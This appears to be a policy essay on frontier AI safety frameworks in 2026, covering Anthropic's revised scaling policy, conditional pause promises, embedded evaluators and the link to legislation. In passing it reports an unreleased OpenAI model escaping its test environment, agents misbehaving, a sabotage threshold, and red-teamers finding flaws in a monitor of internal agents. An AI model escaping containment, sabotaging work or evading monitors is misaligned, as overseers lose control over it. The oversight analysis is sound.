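| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
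| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably needs security near RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by models that a company relies on heavily | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Argue that the models will not sabotage anything in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
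| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects and keep central logs of all critical development work | Argue that neither state-backed thieves nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the first threshold. For automated research, it writes that it cannot guarantee by itself that such advanced AI will be safe.

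Anthropic publishes its plans as goals with dates. In February 2026, for example, it set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of the reward scheme. A dated goal like this is easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

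### What remains of the promise to pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

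Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research. For a model that crosses a weapons threshold, the policy calls for protections, but no longer for a pause if those protections fall short. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Conditional promises make some sense in the two-developer game. A developer that pauses unconditionally gets 0 if its rival continues. Suppose instead that developer A promises to pause for as long as B does, and B can see that A means it. Both get 3 if B pauses, but if B continues, A does too, and both get 1. B now does better by pausing, even without a fine.

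The promise depends on how quickly A would notice cheating. If B secretly continues and A finds out after a fraction d of the period, B gets 4 until then and 1 afterwards, an average of 1 + 3d. This exceeds the 3 that B would get by keeping the promise if A takes more than two thirds of the period to notice. The real threshold is probably lower, because a secret lead would still benefit B after A discovered it. The promise therefore needs somebody who can look inside both companies.

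Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It concludes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, deciding which companies had to argue that their systems were safe and whether those arguments were good enough. If governments took on this role, Anthropic wants them to align their standards of evidence. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies might fill the role by agreement with the companies. A leading developer thus accepts that developers should not make the final decisions about their own thresholds.

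The rewrite angered people who had taken the old promise at face value. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding.

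Both are right about the text and its reception. But if the old promise was always open to revision just when keeping it would be burdensome, outsiders should have relied on it less than they did, and should treat the current promises the same way. Anthropic has amended the 2026 policy four times. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, less than five months after the rewrite.

Some of the amendments made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The policy also contains something close to METR's escape clause. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an account of its rivals, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to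 encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve. METR had also wanted the company to tell state authorities.

### When progress doubles

One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has become twice as fast. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation for training and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective" computation.

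Twice as fast means two years' progress in one. Effective computation ordinarily grows ninefold a year, so in the accelerated year it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold (9 × 2).

The 81-fold test is demanding for automated research because AI researchers can improve methods quickly but cannot build chip factories in a few months. If computation still grew threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3. Progress in methods would have to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast.

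Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, so a company that sped up only by buying more chips would not cross the threshold.

Version 3.4 clarified how the threshold applies when AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose that human researchers were running out of ideas, and AI kept progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, although AI would be responsible for half the progress on the scale used here. The company wants to detect when AI improvements start to speed up further improvement, and steady progress is weaker evidence of that. It admits that the threshold "has proven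 difficult to operationalize". An outsider would find it even harder to apply, because the calculation depends on the company's own records of its computation and methods.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested basing shared thresholds mainly on a different measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten words. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

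Perplexity, a single number that falls as models improve, would be easier to track than opinions about weapons. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Like training computation, perplexity is only a proxy for any particular dangerous ability.

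### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its own framework, limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, and later shelved the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company interested only in selling its models would have had good reason to find that Astra fell just short of the Critical level.

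OpenAI also paused work on unfinished models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Altman then told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

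Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, so the slowdown was disappointing new investors as well as customers.

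The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. This fixed wait has little effect now but would matter more if development sped up. It adds about 8% to a six-month development cycle but would double a two-week one.

These cases are good evidence that developers can restrain themselves despite competition, but weaker evidence that written commitments restrain them. Only the limits on Astra followed from a threshold in a framework. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic said that no security incident or specific risk had prompted its delay. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, since neither of the situations in which it promises to hold back had publicly arisen. In most of these cases managers used their judgement, and different managers might have decided otherwise.

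Managers can end a voluntary measure they started without telling anyone. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that when OpenAI published its November essay, it was unclear whether the September pause was still in force. An outsider could not have forced OpenAI to begin the pause and cannot check whether it continues.

The laboratories also paused separately, at different times and for different kinds of work. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and cites the September pause as an example. The two developers in the game are in the same situation. Each company's pause did little to reassure the other.

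### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators have since started work at Anthropic.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what the company removed.

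These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over this, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies had already publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

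Anthropic gives METR the best terms of any outside evaluator. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For now, Anthropic can block publication of an outside opinion on one of the thresholds that worry governments most. It says it may widen SecureBio's rights after the review.

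Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. One of them, METR, takes no money from AI developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Another, Faculty, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so Faculty will be evaluating an important partner of its parent company.

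Outside reviews have begun to appear. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August report, one of the section on misaligned models (dated 20 October) and one of the section on automated research (dated 5 November). Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when either the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Unless the trust asked for METR's reviews, Anthropic did more than its policy required.

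OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October. It had let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results on 22 October. The project was useful work on internal deployment, but it did not provide the standing access that OpenAI had promised.

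According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with the supervision of large banks but admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike METR's staff, bank examiners can demand changes, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

The secrecy rules protect trade secrets, but they also make it hard to compare the laboratories, and Anthropic's conditional promises depend on that comparison. METR's embedded team works in isolation, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

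Better access cannot make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure that results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks the problem grows as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

### Whether commitments delay laws or shape them

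Critics worry that voluntary commitments reduce the pressure on legislators to act. A minister who can point to a signed pledge has less reason to spend time on a difficult bill. American federal policy in 2026 fits this worry. NPR reported that the White House Accord signalled no government regulation for now, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.

Defenders reply that the commitments became a model for later laws. Anthropic says that policies like its own informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The company has an interest in saying so, but GovAI also calls such frameworks a foundation for all three. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily for two years when SB 53 required them to, much as METR had hoped.

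The record does not support the simplest version of the critics' argument, that voluntary commitments generally prevent laws. California has passed one, even though many of the companies that made the commitments have their headquarters there. It is also unclear whether Congress would have acted without the commitments. Anthropic attributes federal inaction to a shift towards competitiveness and growth, which could have stopped a bill whatever the companies had promised.

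But the commitments also shaped the laws for the worse. The first frameworks let each company choose its own thresholds, because nobody else was in a position to. The three US state laws and the EU's Code kept this stopgap, so a company can comply with all of them while using a threshold that a public body would reject.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation to go further and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He wants the assessments to cover models that developers use internally, and he describes Anthropic's recent steps as a first attempt to follow the framework voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic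 will publish a more detailed policy on the pace of development by that date.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override those of the US states. The blogger also doubts the strategy behind the essay. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but staying in the lead also means pushing capabilities forward, which gives rivals a reason to hurry. If even the best practices are inadequate, the world gets a faster race in exchange for too little safety.

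In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, OpenAI asks for shared standards that would stop more cautious companies from falling behind, but it proposes no way to enforce them and leaves open what governments should do. The two companies agree that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass certain thresholds, though only Anthropic has said clearly that a law should require this.

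Turning promises into law also changes what companies are willing to promise, because once California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove ambitious commitments. Anthropic deals with this by keeping separate documents. It meets legal requirements such as those of SB 53 through a compliance framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can probably hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but the company remains free to rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy.
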